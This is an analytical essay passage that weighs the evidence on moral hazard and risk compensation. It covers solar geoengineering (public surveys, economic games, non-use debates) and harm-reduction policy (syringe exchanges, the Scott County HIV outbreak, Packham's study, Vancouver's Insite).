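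Keith thought that a measure could pose a moral hazard and still be worth using. He also pointed out that a fallback makes a moderate emissions policy less risky, because the world could use the fallback if the climate proved unusually sensitive. If the fallback works, cutting emissions a little less could be sensible. The danger is that voters and ministers will overestimate how well it works, or will weaken emissions cuts far more than it justifies.

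Many researchers now consider the insurance term "moral hazard" a misnomer. An insurer compensates a policyholder for a loss, but no outside party would compensate humanity for a damaged climate. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 paper by the philosopher David Morrow for the view that "displacing" or "crowding out" emissions cuts is more accurate. The complaint is fair, but "crowding out" also covers competition for money, whereas Keith described political substitution.

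The worry is much older than the term. Wagner and Zizzamia trace it through some 130 years of American environmental history, in which environmentalists have repeatedly distrusted "technofixes" for excusing people from harder, systemic change. Carbon removal and solar geoengineering are the latest examples. This history makes the suspicion less informative, since environmentalists would probably have raised it whether or not a particular fix was likely to weaken prevention, but it doesn't show that they were wrong each time. In his book *Geoengineering*, Wagner writes that carbon removal is now roughly where adaptation was in the mid-1990s, and that solar geoengineering has not come that far.

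### Surveys, donations and Facebook

In the summer of 2013, Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 people in Britain a factsheet on geoengineering that ended with a quotation from an invented scientist, "Professor North" (*Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, 2014). In one group's version, North warned that talk of a "Plan B" would distract countries from cutting emissions. In another's, North welcomed geoengineering because people could carry on driving and flying. In the control group's, North described geoengineering neutrally. People found the warning more convincing than either of the other quotations.

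Corner and Pidgeon then asked participants whether knowing about geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behavior, and whether it would weaken other people's motivation or make politicians less likely to pursue other climate policies. Those who had read the warning were more likely to expect other people to lose motivation, but no more likely to say they would themselves. Members of environmental groups also expected moral hazard in other people and in politicians. Participants who admitted to it in themselves tended to be skeptical about climate change, have higher social status, and value wealth and power more.

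Some of the skeptics may have been doing little to cut emissions anyway, though wealthier people tend to have larger carbon footprints. The study is better evidence of who fears moral hazard than of how much exists, because people are bad at predicting how they will react to something they have only just heard of. Only 2 percent of the sample said they knew a fair amount or a great deal about geoengineering.

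A better test is to tell only some people about solar geoengineering and compare the two groups' support for emissions cuts. Cherry and colleagues did this with 1,571 Americans in June 2020. Half read a summary of solar geoengineering, and everyone then said how they would vote on a national carbon tax of $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 65.5 percent among those who hadn't read the summary and 68.7 percent among those who had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and opinions, the researchers estimated a statistically significant increase of 3.5 points, which came entirely from people with egalitarian or communitarian views.

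The adjusted figure deserves some caution. It adjusts for participants' opinions on whether the tax would work and whether it would hurt the local economy, but they gave those opinions after reading the summary, which could have changed them. The control group read nothing, so any reminder about climate change might have had the same effect. The simple comparison is still useful to a skeptic of moral hazard, because the sample is large enough to roughly rule out a fall in support of more than a point or two.

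Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found a similar response in Germany, where people who read about injecting aerosols became more willing to pay for carbon offsets. They may have disliked the idea so much that they would pay to make it unnecessary. This is close to risk salience, except that people are alarmed partly by the protective work itself.

The main evidence for moral hazard comes from Raimi and colleagues (2019). They found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emissions cuts, most clearly when they presented the technology as a major solution to climate change. This fits the pattern of the painted crosswalks. It also means that the reassuring results from other surveys apply to sober descriptions of geoengineering that include its risks, not to the kind a company would write to sell it.

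The largest experiment, reported in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022), reached about 340,000 people on Facebook. It tested whether messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal changed people's willingness to support a large American environmental organization. These messages mostly made no difference compared with ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings, which is consistent with Raimi's result.

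Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, suspected that earlier findings conflicted because the studies used different methods. Because people who know that a study is about climate change may give the answers they think researchers want, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo told 2,284 Americans that the study was about current topics, and placed the relevant text among others on abortion and gene editing. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary emissions cuts and a third about racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had just earned to a climate charity, click on a climate petition, rate a carbon tax, and say whether they planned to reduce their own emissions.

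The geoengineering text had no significant effect on any of these measures. About 15 percent of people in each group donated to the climate charity. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points, but a 5-point drop would still mean losing a third of the donors. Average support for the carbon tax was 3.71 out of 5 among those who read about geoengineering and 3.80 among those who read about racism, a difference small enough to be chance.

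The gap was wider between the two groups that read about climate change. Those who read about emissions cuts rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who read about geoengineering. The group that read about racism was close to the geoengineering group, at 3.29. If the difference isn't due to chance, reading about emissions cuts helped a little and reading about geoengineering did no harm. A newspaper that replaced an article on wind power with one on geoengineering would then lose that small benefit, but only because the two topics compete for readers' limited attention.

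Like the adaptation experiments, these studies taken together find no general loss of support for prevention. The geoengineering research differs in having at least one well-known result that does show a loss, and that result suggests overselling is the cause.

### Games with real money

People answer surveys alone, whereas governments respond to each other. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play 15 rounds of a game in groups of three, with everybody facing losses from an approaching disaster. In each round, players received 100 units of an experimental currency and could invest some in reducing the whole group's losses, which represented cutting emissions. Each player would have been better off leaving this investment to the others. The players' choices affected their earnings, which averaged about $21.

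For the first five rounds, everyone played this basic game, and average investment was about 48 units. From the sixth round, players in some groups could also deploy geoengineering at no cost after seeing how much their group had invested. The highest level that anyone chose applied to everyone. Players preferred different levels, and too much or too little was costly to them. The moral hazard hypothesis predicts that having this option would reduce investment. Investment fell over time in both sets of groups, as it usually does in such games, but it fell less where geoengineering was available, averaging 41 units compared with 33 in the groups without it.

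The likely reason is that players feared others would deploy too much geoengineering. Deployment was about 25 percent above the best level for the group, usually because the player who wanted the most cooling imposed it on the rest. A player who invested more in emissions cuts could reduce the others' need for geoengineering and so lower the risk that they would use too much.

That motive depends on geoengineering being unpleasant for somebody. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, varied the chance that geoengineering would fail. In this version, a failed deployment left all the players with nothing. Players invested more in emissions cuts when the chance of failure was substantial, but not significantly more when it was only 10 percent.

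This matters for research policy because some of the public's current resolve to cut emissions may come from alarm at an untested technology, and successful research would reduce that alarm. None of these studies lasts long enough to show how people who have just learned of a frightening idea would behave after twenty years of careful trials had made it seem routine.

### A policymaker who expects the worst

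The moral hazard objection can also itself cause harm if officials withhold useful protection because they wrongly expect the public to make less effort. Andrews, Delton and Kline tested for both this problem and moral hazard itself in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). They describe the game in more detail in *Climate Games* (2024).

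Five people recruited online formed a group. Four were "citizens" with 100 tokens each, worth a cent apiece, and the fifth was a "policymaker" with 60 tokens. A disaster was certain to wipe out all five players' tokens unless the citizens together contributed 160, an average of 40 each. The policymaker could not contribute and only decided whether to use geoengineering.

Geoengineering was free in this game. If it worked, it stopped the disaster completely, and if it failed, the group was no worse off. The computer drew the chance of success at random from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent and showed it to the policymaker. The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not the odds or the result. Each citizen then decided how much to contribute, without talking to the others.

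Citizens had good reason to keep contributing. If the others did their share, a citizen who contributed 40 tokens would keep 60 for certain, while one who contributed nothing would keep 100 only if geoengineering worked. Contributing nothing made sense only if the odds of that were better than 60 percent, and the five possible odds averaged 50 percent. Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering, even though they might have guessed that policymakers mostly used it when the odds were good, which would have made it more tempting to contribute nothing.

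The policymakers should therefore have used it every time. When geoengineering had a 90 percent chance of working, 99 percent of them did, but when it had a 10 percent chance, only 39 percent did. Andrews and colleagues concluded that those who declined were anticipating moral hazard. The formula for offsetting behavior shows why this fear would matter most at low odds. Geoengineering with a 10 percent chance of success removes a tenth of the danger, so its benefit disappears if the chance that citizens fall short of 160 tokens rises by 11 percent. At 90 percent odds, that chance would have to rise tenfold. A policymaker who expected even a small loss of effort would therefore refuse geoengineering at 10 percent odds and accept it at 90 percent.

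A second experiment made it easier for citizens to be overconfident by not telling half of them the possible odds. A separate control group had no policymaker and heard nothing about geoengineering. Contributions averaged about 50 tokens in every version. They were very slightly lower where the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the researchers consider the difference unimportant.

The evidence about the citizens is stronger than the evidence about the policymakers, because Andrews and colleagues inferred the policymakers' fears from their choices. Some policymakers may not have bothered with a tool that would probably fail. Refusing it also did little harm at the odds where refusals were most common. If the citizens fell short in 20 of every 100 groups, a tool with a 10 percent chance of working would save two of those groups. The players who made the decisions were ordinary people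 risking 60 cents, with no voters or lobbyists to worry about.

Still, experts have behaved much as the policymakers did. Keith reported in 2000 that policy analysts were arguing over whether public reports should discuss geoengineering, because officials might take it too seriously and put off emissions cuts. Corner and Pidgeon cite a review that attributes the near-silence on the subject before 2006 to the same worry. During those years, no one had tested whether the public would react as the experts feared.

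### What surveys can't show about governments and oil companies

Critics can accept all of these results and still object, because citizens don't set emissions targets. An oil company doesn't need the public to become less concerned if it can persuade a minister to delay emissions cuts. Lin (2013), in a legal analysis, concluded that geoengineering offers "a strong economic, political, and psychological temptation" to leave difficult and costly action to future generations. A minister feels this temptation more than a survey participant does, because the minister would face the cost of cutting emissions while in office, but the consequences of relying on a haze would come long afterward.

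Carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide at power stations and burying it, is a precedent. After countries agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, Australia and the United States announced that they would not ratify it and began promoting carbon capture instead. Both had economic reasons to oppose the treaty and might have rejected it anyway. But the technology was something they could support while rejecting the treaty, and a survey of Australian voters would not have detected its use in this way.

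Even some supporters of research expect solar geoengineering to weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief on Wagner's website, calls the crowding-out effect "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use the technology as another reason to do too little about emissions. It adds that none of this is an excuse for not doing the research.

Others argue that the danger is exaggerated because no serious scientist or politician regards geoengineering as more than a supplement to emissions cuts. That reasonably described the debate when Corner and Pidgeon reported this view in 2014, but it is a weak guide to how a government might behave during an expensive energy transition. Another reply, which they attribute to the philosopher Benjamin Hale, is that critics compare actual climate policy with a more ambitious policy they imagine would exist if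 nobody had mentioned geoengineering, and nobody can check whether it would. This is a problem for the critics, but equally for anyone who claims that geoengineering isn't used as an excuse for cutting emissions less.

As with adaptation, ending research on solar geoengineering probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it as an excuse not to cut emissions. A lobbyist can mention an untested method as easily as a tested one, and can describe it more favorably while nobody knows the side effects. Research might weaken the lobbyist's argument by finding serious problems.

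But geoengineering research, unlike planning for floods, can also create new commercial interests. In 2022 the company Make Sunsets released a small amount of reflective material without authorization and began selling "cooling credits" to pay for larger attempts. A firm that bought these credits instead of cutting its emissions would be doing what the critics fear. Governments could prevent much of this by refusing to count the credits toward any emissions target. That would make it harder to use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions, while leaving scientists free to study it.

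### Non-use or more research

The most organized opposition is the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which grew out of an academic article published in January 2022. Hundreds of researchers have signed its open letter, which asks governments to make five commitments, including no public funding for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments and no patents. Moral hazard is part of their case, but their main arguments are that existing international institutions can't govern the technology fairly or effectively, and that its risks are unacceptable. Evidence that the prospect of solar geoengineering doesn't weaken voters' support for cutting emissions addresses neither argument.

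The moral hazard objection remains prominent, though. On November 24, 2026, two days after the Antalya talks ended, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presented a new article by an international group of scholars. Its lead author, the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, said that solar geoengineering would hide the warming and make the emissions behind it "easier to continue". The group argues that international law requires countries not to develop the technology. It criticizes a working paper published by UNEP in May, which found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change but that further research would be prudent under global coordination.

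Much of this dispute depends on what research could discover. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist in the group, says that only full-scale deployment would reveal what the haze does to the climate and ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the consequences. If he is right, small experiments would reveal little to offset any moral hazard they create. But they may still be useful. A small trial can't predict how the haze would affect the Indian monsoon, but it can show how particles clump or react with ozone, and a bad result could rule out a method.

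Interest in solar geoengineering is growing because emissions cuts have been too slow. UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century, according to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* (2026). In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening deliberately in the climate, as Heatmap reported in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit whose climate program organized the meeting, called the second election of Donald Trump "a nail in the coffin". By his account, people turned to geoengineering because prevention had failed. If a future study finds weak emissions policies in countries that fund this research, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the weak policies or the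 research came first.

Public funding has followed cautiously. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a federal research program of $100 million to $200 million over five years. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives European officials four scenarios, set in 2036, to practice making decisions about stratospheric aerosols. Countries have agreed on much less. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither.

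Private investors are also entering the field. A French report from October 2026, summarized by the Planetary Security Initiative in *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026), warns that private actors' growing influence ties solar geoengineering to a wider agenda of technological acceleration. The non-use campaign's full list of commitments would restrain private companies, because it bans outdoor experiments and patents as well as public funding. But ending public funding is the easiest commitment for a government to adopt, since it requires no new law and saves money. A government that stopped there would leave the research to companies that need customers. Those companies have the strongest reason to present solar geoengineering as a major solution to climate change, and that description reduced support for emissions cuts in Raimi's experiment.

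## Syringe exchange and supervised drug consumption

Risk compensation is more plausible in drug policy than in climate policy, because the person a clean syringe protects also decides how often to inject. It is also easier to test, because researchers can count infections, arrests and deaths as well as ask people what they would do.

Harm reduction means reducing the health and social harms of drug use without requiring people to stop. The Trimbos Institute's *Harm reduction services in the Netherlands* takes this definition from the European Union's drug monitoring agency. A syringe exchange hands out sterile syringes and collects used ones. At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have brought while staff watch for overdoses.

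The idea spread from the Netherlands, where heroin use had surged in the 1970s. In 1981 a group of drug users in Rotterdam formed the Junkiebond, or junkies' union, and began an underground syringe program to protect people from hepatitis B, according to IDPC's *A brief history of drug user self-organisations* (2017). *Harm reduction in the USA* (Des Jarlais, 2017) reports that Amsterdam opened a small exchange after a large pharmacy in the city center stopped selling syringes to drug users. A year later the city began testing for HIV and found that more than 30 percent of the people who injected drugs had it. The health department then rapidly expanded the exchange.

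Tests in Britain found a severe HIV epidemic among people who injected drugs in Edinburgh, a moderate one in London and little HIV elsewhere. Health officials visited New York, where half of the people who injected drugs already had the virus, then ran pilot syringe exchanges in several cities, evaluated them quickly and expanded them. Liverpool got the idea at a conference in Dublin in 1985, when officials from the regional health authority asked San Francisco's director of health promotion what he would have done differently in 1980. His answer was needle exchange, according to the Wellcome Collection.

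Both countries tried exchanges first and studied them as they went. The US Congress asked for proof in advance.

### "The wrong message"

In April 1998 the House of Representatives debated a permanent ban on federal money for syringes. Gerald Solomon, the New York Republican who introduced the bill, said that President Clinton's support for exchanges was part of "an intolerable message to our Nation's children" that drug use is a way of life. He claimed in the same speech that exchanges "increase illegal drug use" (*Prohibiting the Expenditure of Federal Funds for Distribution of Needles or Syringes*, Congressional Record, 1998).

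The complaint about a message from the White House is a normalization claim, and it concerns children who may never see an exchange. Solomon's other claim also covers risk compensation among people who already inject. Either effect could occur without the other, so a study of an exchange's clients can test for risk compensation but provides almost no evidence about the children.

Other opponents mostly objected to the message that exchanges sent. New Jersey's governor, Christie Whitman, agreed with Clinton's own drug policy director, Barry McCaffrey, that exchanges "send the wrong message to our children by condoning illegal drug use" (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Lauds U.S. Drug Czar's Opposition to Needle Exchange Programs*, 1998). Senator John Ashcroft said that the administration's support "accepts and encourages drug use as a way of life". Accepting drug use is different from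 encouraging it, and someone can think it wrong for a government to hand out injecting equipment whatever the effect on drug use. No study of drug use could answer that objection.

Along with conservatives, many African Americans, whose neighborhoods were suffering most from crack cocaine, adamantly opposed syringe exchanges. One opponent called New York City's pilot program "genocide".

Solomon's most plausible evidence came from Vancouver, where people who used the exchange had higher rates of HIV than other people who injected drugs. But an exchange tends to attract people who inject often and have most reason to worry about infection, so its clients could have higher rates even if it lowered the risk for each of them. Julie Bruneau and Martin Schechter, whose two Canadian studies critics cited most, publicly objected that American officials had misread the studies. Schechter said his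 work showed that exchanges were necessary but not sufficient, according to the Drug Policy Alliance (1998), which campaigns for drug law reform.

The argument that exchanges do more harm than good is still common. *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* (McKenna, 2025), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, lists it among the messages behind recent moves by states and towns to restrict or close exchanges.

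### The funding ban

In 1988 Congress barred the Department of Health and Human Services from funding syringe exchanges until its secretary found them "safe and effective", the standard for new medicines. The government also refused to fund research on exchanges. Des Jarlais calls this a catch-22, because programs couldn't get federal money without research, but researchers had little money and few programs to study.

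Private foundations paid for some of the early studies. In Tacoma, Washington, researchers found that people who used the exchange caught hepatitis B less often than people who didn't. This comparison has the same weakness as Solomon's, but probably in the opposite direction, since cautious people may have been more likely to use the exchange. Researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, avoided the problem by testing returned syringes. The share containing HIV antibodies fell over time, which suggested that fewer people were using each syringe. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate the reduction in infections, so their result depends partly on the model, but not on people telling the truth about sharing.

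The federal government began to fund research in the 1990s. On April 20, 1998, the health secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that syringe exchanges reduce HIV transmission and "do not encourage the use of illegal drugs". In the same statement, HHS (1998) said that federal funding would remain restricted and that communities should use their own money.

Shalala had been willing to defend federal funding before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decision Against Funding Needle Plan Draws Fire*, but the White House expected to lose. Rahm Emanuel, a Clinton adviser, said that Congress would have immediately rejected the funding and that the fight would have scared off local governments. AIDS groups expected local programs to fail without federal help. McCaffrey still objected to the message that funding would send, but the White House's stated reason for keeping the ban was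 political. It had just rejected the claim that exchanges increase drug use.

Nine days after Shalala's announcement, the House passed Solomon's bill. Tom DeLay, the Republican whip, said Clinton had "raised the white flag of surrender", as California Healthline's *NEEDLE EXCHANGE* reported. The administration opposed the bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1998), arguing that the health secretary should keep the authority to judge the science. The Senate later voted 52 to 46 to add a similar ban to a tobacco bill, according to *Needle ban could halt some indirect research*. Neither bill became law, but Congress kept renewing the restriction in its spending bills. It lifted the ban in 2009, restored it in 2011 and relaxed it at the end of 2015.

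Since then exchanges have been able to spend federal money on staff, rent and other services, but not on syringes. Des Jarlais considers this restriction mostly symbolic because syringes are a small part of the cost. A federal grant that covers the rent also frees local money for syringes, so the restriction can hardly affect how much anyone injects. It makes more sense as a response to concern about the message that funding sends, since it lets the government say that it doesn't buy syringes for drug users.

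### Scott County, Indiana

Congress relaxed the ban in 2015 after an HIV outbreak in Scott County, a rural area of southeastern Indiana with about 24,000 people. The county had usually recorded fewer than five new infections a year. Syringe exchange was illegal in Indiana.

There had been warnings. HCPLive describes a call for exchanges in 2008 and an outbreak in 2010 and 2011 of hepatitis C, which also spreads through shared syringes. In 2013 the region's only HIV testing provider closed after funding cuts.

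On January 23, 2015, the state began investigating 11 HIV infections. By April 21 it had found 135 in a community of 4,200 people, according to *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015). Of the 135 people infected, 108 said they injected drugs, and all 108 injected oxymorphone, a prescription painkiller. They reported injecting 4 to 15 times a day, often with shared syringes, and in some families three generations injected together.

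Governor Mike Pence resisted a syringe exchange. Many opponents thought it would enable drug use, according to WVPE (2025), an Indiana public radio station. On March 26, 62 days after the investigation began, Pence declared a public health emergency and allowed a temporary exchange. "I do not support needle exchange as anti-drug policy," he said during a visit to the county. By November 1 the state had diagnosed 181 infections. The total eventually reached 235, about 1 percent of the county's population, according to WKNO (2021).

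Health officials credit the exchange with ending the outbreak. Syringe sharing fell by 88 percent after it opened, according to Infection Control Today, and in 2020 the county had one new case. But Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford of Yale modeled the outbreak and concluded that the response came after infections had peaked and probably had little effect on the epidemic's course (Medical Xpress, *New study finds HIV outbreak in Indiana could have been prevented*, 2018). New infections may already have been falling because much of the network of people who shared syringes had HIV by then, so the later fall in cases is weaker evidence for the exchange than officials suggest.

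In the same model, a response at the start of 2013 could have kept infections to 56 or fewer, and one in April 2011 to ten or fewer, according to The Nation's *Mike Pence Is Still to Blame for an HIV Outbreak in Indiana*. These estimates don't isolate the effect of withholding syringes, because better testing could have achieved much of the reduction. Brown University researchers estimated from a separate model that having an exchange in place before the outbreak could have cut new infections by 90 percent, NPR reported. That would be about 210 people in the final total.

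The Brown estimate assumes that people in a small, suspicious town would have used the exchange. If it had worked only half as well, it would still have prevented more than 100 lifelong infections. The director of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the lifetime cost of treating the outbreak's patients at about $100 million. Opponents would need to show that an exchange would have led to enough extra drug use to outweigh these infections and costs, and the research in 2015 gave little reason to think so.

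In June 2021 the county's commissioners nevertheless voted 2 to 1 to close the exchange at the end of the year. Their president, Mike Jones, said it was causing more overdoses and that he didn't buy alcoholics "a bottle of whiskey", according to Indiana Public Media's *Scott County Commissioners Vote To End Groundbreaking Needle Exchange* (2021). Giving them a clean glass would be a closer comparison, since an exchange doesn't supply the drug. The benefits of an exchange are also harder to notice than overdoses in a small county, because people don't see the infections it prevents.

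### HIV, injecting and overdose

By 1998 a national AIDS commission, the CDC and the National Academies had all reviewed the research and supported exchanges as a way to reduce HIV. Later reviews mostly agree. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 58 percent lower rate of new HIV infections among people who inject drugs. That matches the result for the six strongest studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Aspinall and colleagues. Across all the studies they pooled, the reduction was 34 percent and could have been due to chance. The studies were observational, so differences between people who use exchanges and people who don't could have pushed the estimates either way.

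The reviews have also generally found that clients don't inject more and that exchanges don't create new drug users. Many of the underlying studies are small and rely on what people say about their own drug use. A randomized trial in Anchorage, Alaska, published in 2003, is better evidence. Researchers assigned several hundred people who injected drugs either to an exchange or to training in how to buy syringes from pharmacies. The exchange group did not inject more often than the pharmacy group. The trial had no group without access to clean syringes, though, so it tested only whether exchanges encourage drug use more than pharmacies do.

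Researchers have done much less to test whether exchanges normalize drug use. A survey of clients would miss a teenager who tries heroin because the county seems to tolerate it. Researchers would have to compare youth drug use in places with and without exchanges, and account for places with more drug use being more likely to open one.

Even a small increase in injecting could matter, because a clean syringe protects against infection but not against overdose, much as seat belts left Peltzman's pedestrians unprotected. Suppose that HIV accounts for a share *s* of the total harm from injecting, overdoses account for the rest, and clean syringes cut the HIV harm per injection by a fraction *r*. The increase in injecting, *g*, that cancels the benefit then satisfies

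(1 + *g*)(1 − *sr*) = 1.

Suppose an exchange cuts the HIV harm from each injection by 58 percent (*r* = 0.58). If HIV makes up half of the total harm from injecting, injecting has to rise by 41 percent before the exchange does net harm, but if HIV makes up a tenth, the threshold is only 6 percent. HIV's share fell as treatment made the disease less deadly and as fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, made each injection more likely to kill. Fentanyl began to spread through the American drug supply around 2013. An exchange that was clearly worthwhile in 1990 could therefore do net harm in 2015, even if its clients responded to it in the same way.

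### Packham's study of new exchanges

The most serious evidence against exchanges comes from *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022). Packham compared changes in HIV diagnoses and drug deaths in 79 US counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with changes in counties that had no exchange. This difference-in-differences design controls for permanent differences between counties and for national trends. Her preferred version also controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a change in drug law.

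New HIV diagnoses fell by about 1 per 100,000 people a year, or 15 percent. Opioid deaths rose by about 2 per 100,000, or 22 percent, though the margin of error is wide, running from roughly 3 to 40 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean the policy backfired, since two extra deaths are worse than one extra case of a treatable infection.

Packham estimated an increase in opioid deaths in all 105 versions of her analysis, and the increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 76. Before the exchanges opened, deaths in the two groups of counties had followed similar trends. Deaths from alcohol and traffic accidents didn't change significantly when exchanges opened, which makes a general decline in these counties' health a less likely explanation. The HIV result is less secure, because the CDC withholds small counts and 16 states didn't supply the missing numbers.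 Packham entered zero where she had no figure, but found that this choice made little difference.

She suggests three reasons why deaths might rise. Free supplies make injecting cheaper, clients meet other users who can introduce them to new drugs, and people may take an exchange as a sign that the police will be lenient. Arrests for opioid possession rose by 13 to 28 percent after exchanges opened, which fits these explanations but would also fit more opioids arriving for some other reason.

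McKenna argued in a reply that exchanges may open because fentanyl has arrived. If local health workers see fentanyl in their town and persuade the county to open an exchange, the exchange can appear responsible for a rise in deaths that fentanyl caused. Similar trends beforehand don't rule this out, because fentanyl can reach a town suddenly. Controlling for statewide events doesn't either, because fentanyl can reach one county long before another. Deaths also jumped in the year the exchanges opened, which is early for a new program to have changed drug use across a county.

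Some of McKenna's other objections are less convincing. She says Packham left out exchanges that opened and later closed, so those remaining were in places with the worst drug problems. Packham's records are incomplete, but she could identify only two closures, too few to explain the result. McKenna also points out that exchange clients are four to five times as likely as other drug users to enter recovery and stay in it, but people thinking about quitting may be more likely to visit an exchange. Packham found little sign that an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, led clients into recovery, since only 1 percent of them accepted a referral to treatment.

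The effect is also surprisingly large. If an exchange reached a third of the people in a county at risk of a fatal opioid overdose, and affected nobody else, the death rate among those it reached would have to rise by about 65 percent to produce a 22 percent increase across the county. Clients in the Anchorage trial showed no sign of such a change. But the trial took place before fentanyl was common, when an extra injection or a new dealer was less dangerous.

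Packham's results undermine the claim that exchanges never make drug use worse, but they are too uncertain to show that exchanges increased deaths. A comparison that measured fentanyl in each county's drug supply, perhaps from police seizures, would help decide between her explanation and McKenna's. IDPC's *Needle and syringe programmes save lives* (2023), from a network that supports harm reduction, responds to *The Economist*'s coverage of the study by citing New Zealand, which adopted exchanges early and largely avoided an HIV epidemic among people who inject drugs. New Zealand's experience is a good reason to open an exchange where HIV could spread, but it has little bearing on overdoses in rural America.

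Packham thinks money for treatment might save more lives. She reports the largest rise in deaths in rural and poor counties, where treatment is hard to find, although the differences between types of county are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. If she is right, the remedy in a place like Scott County would be to add treatment. Closing the exchange would bring back the danger of HIV, and people would still inject fentanyl.

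### Vancouver's Insite

Supervised consumption sites address overdose directly, because staff can give oxygen or naloxone, the overdose antidote, within moments. They are also a stronger test of the opponents' case, because a site that prevents deaths removes the strongest reason not to inject, and a government that licenses one can hardly deny that it tolerates drug use there.

Insite, the first legal supervised drug consumption site in North America, opened in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside in September 2003. In a 2011 study in *The Lancet*, Brandon Marshall and colleagues used coroners' records to map 290 fatal overdoses in the city between 2001 and 2005, and compared the area within 500 meters of Insite with the rest of Vancouver. Near the site, the overdose death rate fell by 35 percent after Insite opened, from 254 to 165 per 100,000 people a year, compared with a fall of 9 percent in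 the rest of the city.

The comparison rules out a change that affected all of Vancouver equally, such as weaker heroin, but not one specific to the neighborhood. Police began a crackdown there in April 2003, a few months before Insite opened, and critics argued that it drove drug users elsewhere. If so, some deaths may have occurred outside the area instead, although the death rate elsewhere didn't rise. The result is also close to the limit of statistical significance, and it comes from one site in the years before fentanyl.

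Still, Marshall's result is evidence against backfire. If the prospect of rescue had made people much more reckless, deaths should have risen near Insite, particularly because most of its clients also injected unsupervised elsewhere. Marshall's study and Packham's share a basic weakness, since something else may have changed in the area at about the same time. Someone who dismisses Packham's result for this reason should also be cautious about Marshall's.

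### Governments turn against harm reduction

Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the federal government could not shut Insite, and dozens of other sites later opened across the country. Provinces have since begun to close them. Ontario passed a law in 2024 that banned sites within 200 meters of schools and child care centers, and most of the ten sites it affected had closed by the end of March 2025. The province replaced them with treatment centers that don't offer supervised consumption. Alberta closed the site in Red Deer the same spring.

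Ontario's main argument was about crime and discarded needles near children. That is a complaint about harm to neighbors, and it doesn't depend on drug users becoming more reckless. A site can save its clients' lives and still make a street worse to live on, and the *Lancet* study doesn't establish how to weigh those effects against each other. Moving a site might address the complaint while still protecting its clients, but closing it without opening another removes that protection.

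The White House's *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on July 24, directs the US health secretary to ensure that certain federal grants do not fund "harm reduction" or "safe consumption" efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". It also orders a legal review of organizations that receive federal housing money and run consumption sites or knowingly distribute drug equipment, and threatens them with prosecution and the loss of their funds.

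HHS itself concluded in 1998 that syringe exchanges reduce HIV, and Packham's study, the best evidence on the order's side, found the same. Yet the word "only" in the order implies that these programs protect nobody, in which case any increase in drug use would make them harmful.

Five days later, the agency that awards the grants said it would still pay for naloxone and test kits but not for syringes or smoking kits, according to Hurley and Mattson (2025), in *White House Executive Order shifts federal approach to homelessness, mental illness*. Risk compensation can't explain this choice. Naloxone also makes drug use safer, and the risk of death it reduces should deter people more than the risk of infection that clean syringes reduce. The distinction makes more sense if the objection is to approving of drug use, because syringes are equipment for taking drugs and naloxone is not. The Network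 for Public Health Law warns in *The July 2025 Executive Order and the State of Harm Reduction* (2025) that separating acceptable from unacceptable programs in this way is dangerous. CHLPI (2025), a health law center at Harvard, objects that the agency presents harm reduction and treatment as alternatives, even though many exchanges refer people to treatment.

Indiana came close to ending its exchanges in 2026. The law authorizing them was due to expire on July 1, and the state's prosecutors told legislators that exchanges facilitated drug use and caused a "proliferation of needles", as Mirror Indy (2026) reported. The legislature extended the law for five years, allowing six counties to continue their programs. Governor Mike Braun, who had voted against the original law in 2015, let the extension take effect without signing it, according to Indiana Public Media's *Braun declines to sign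 needle exchange extension* (2026).

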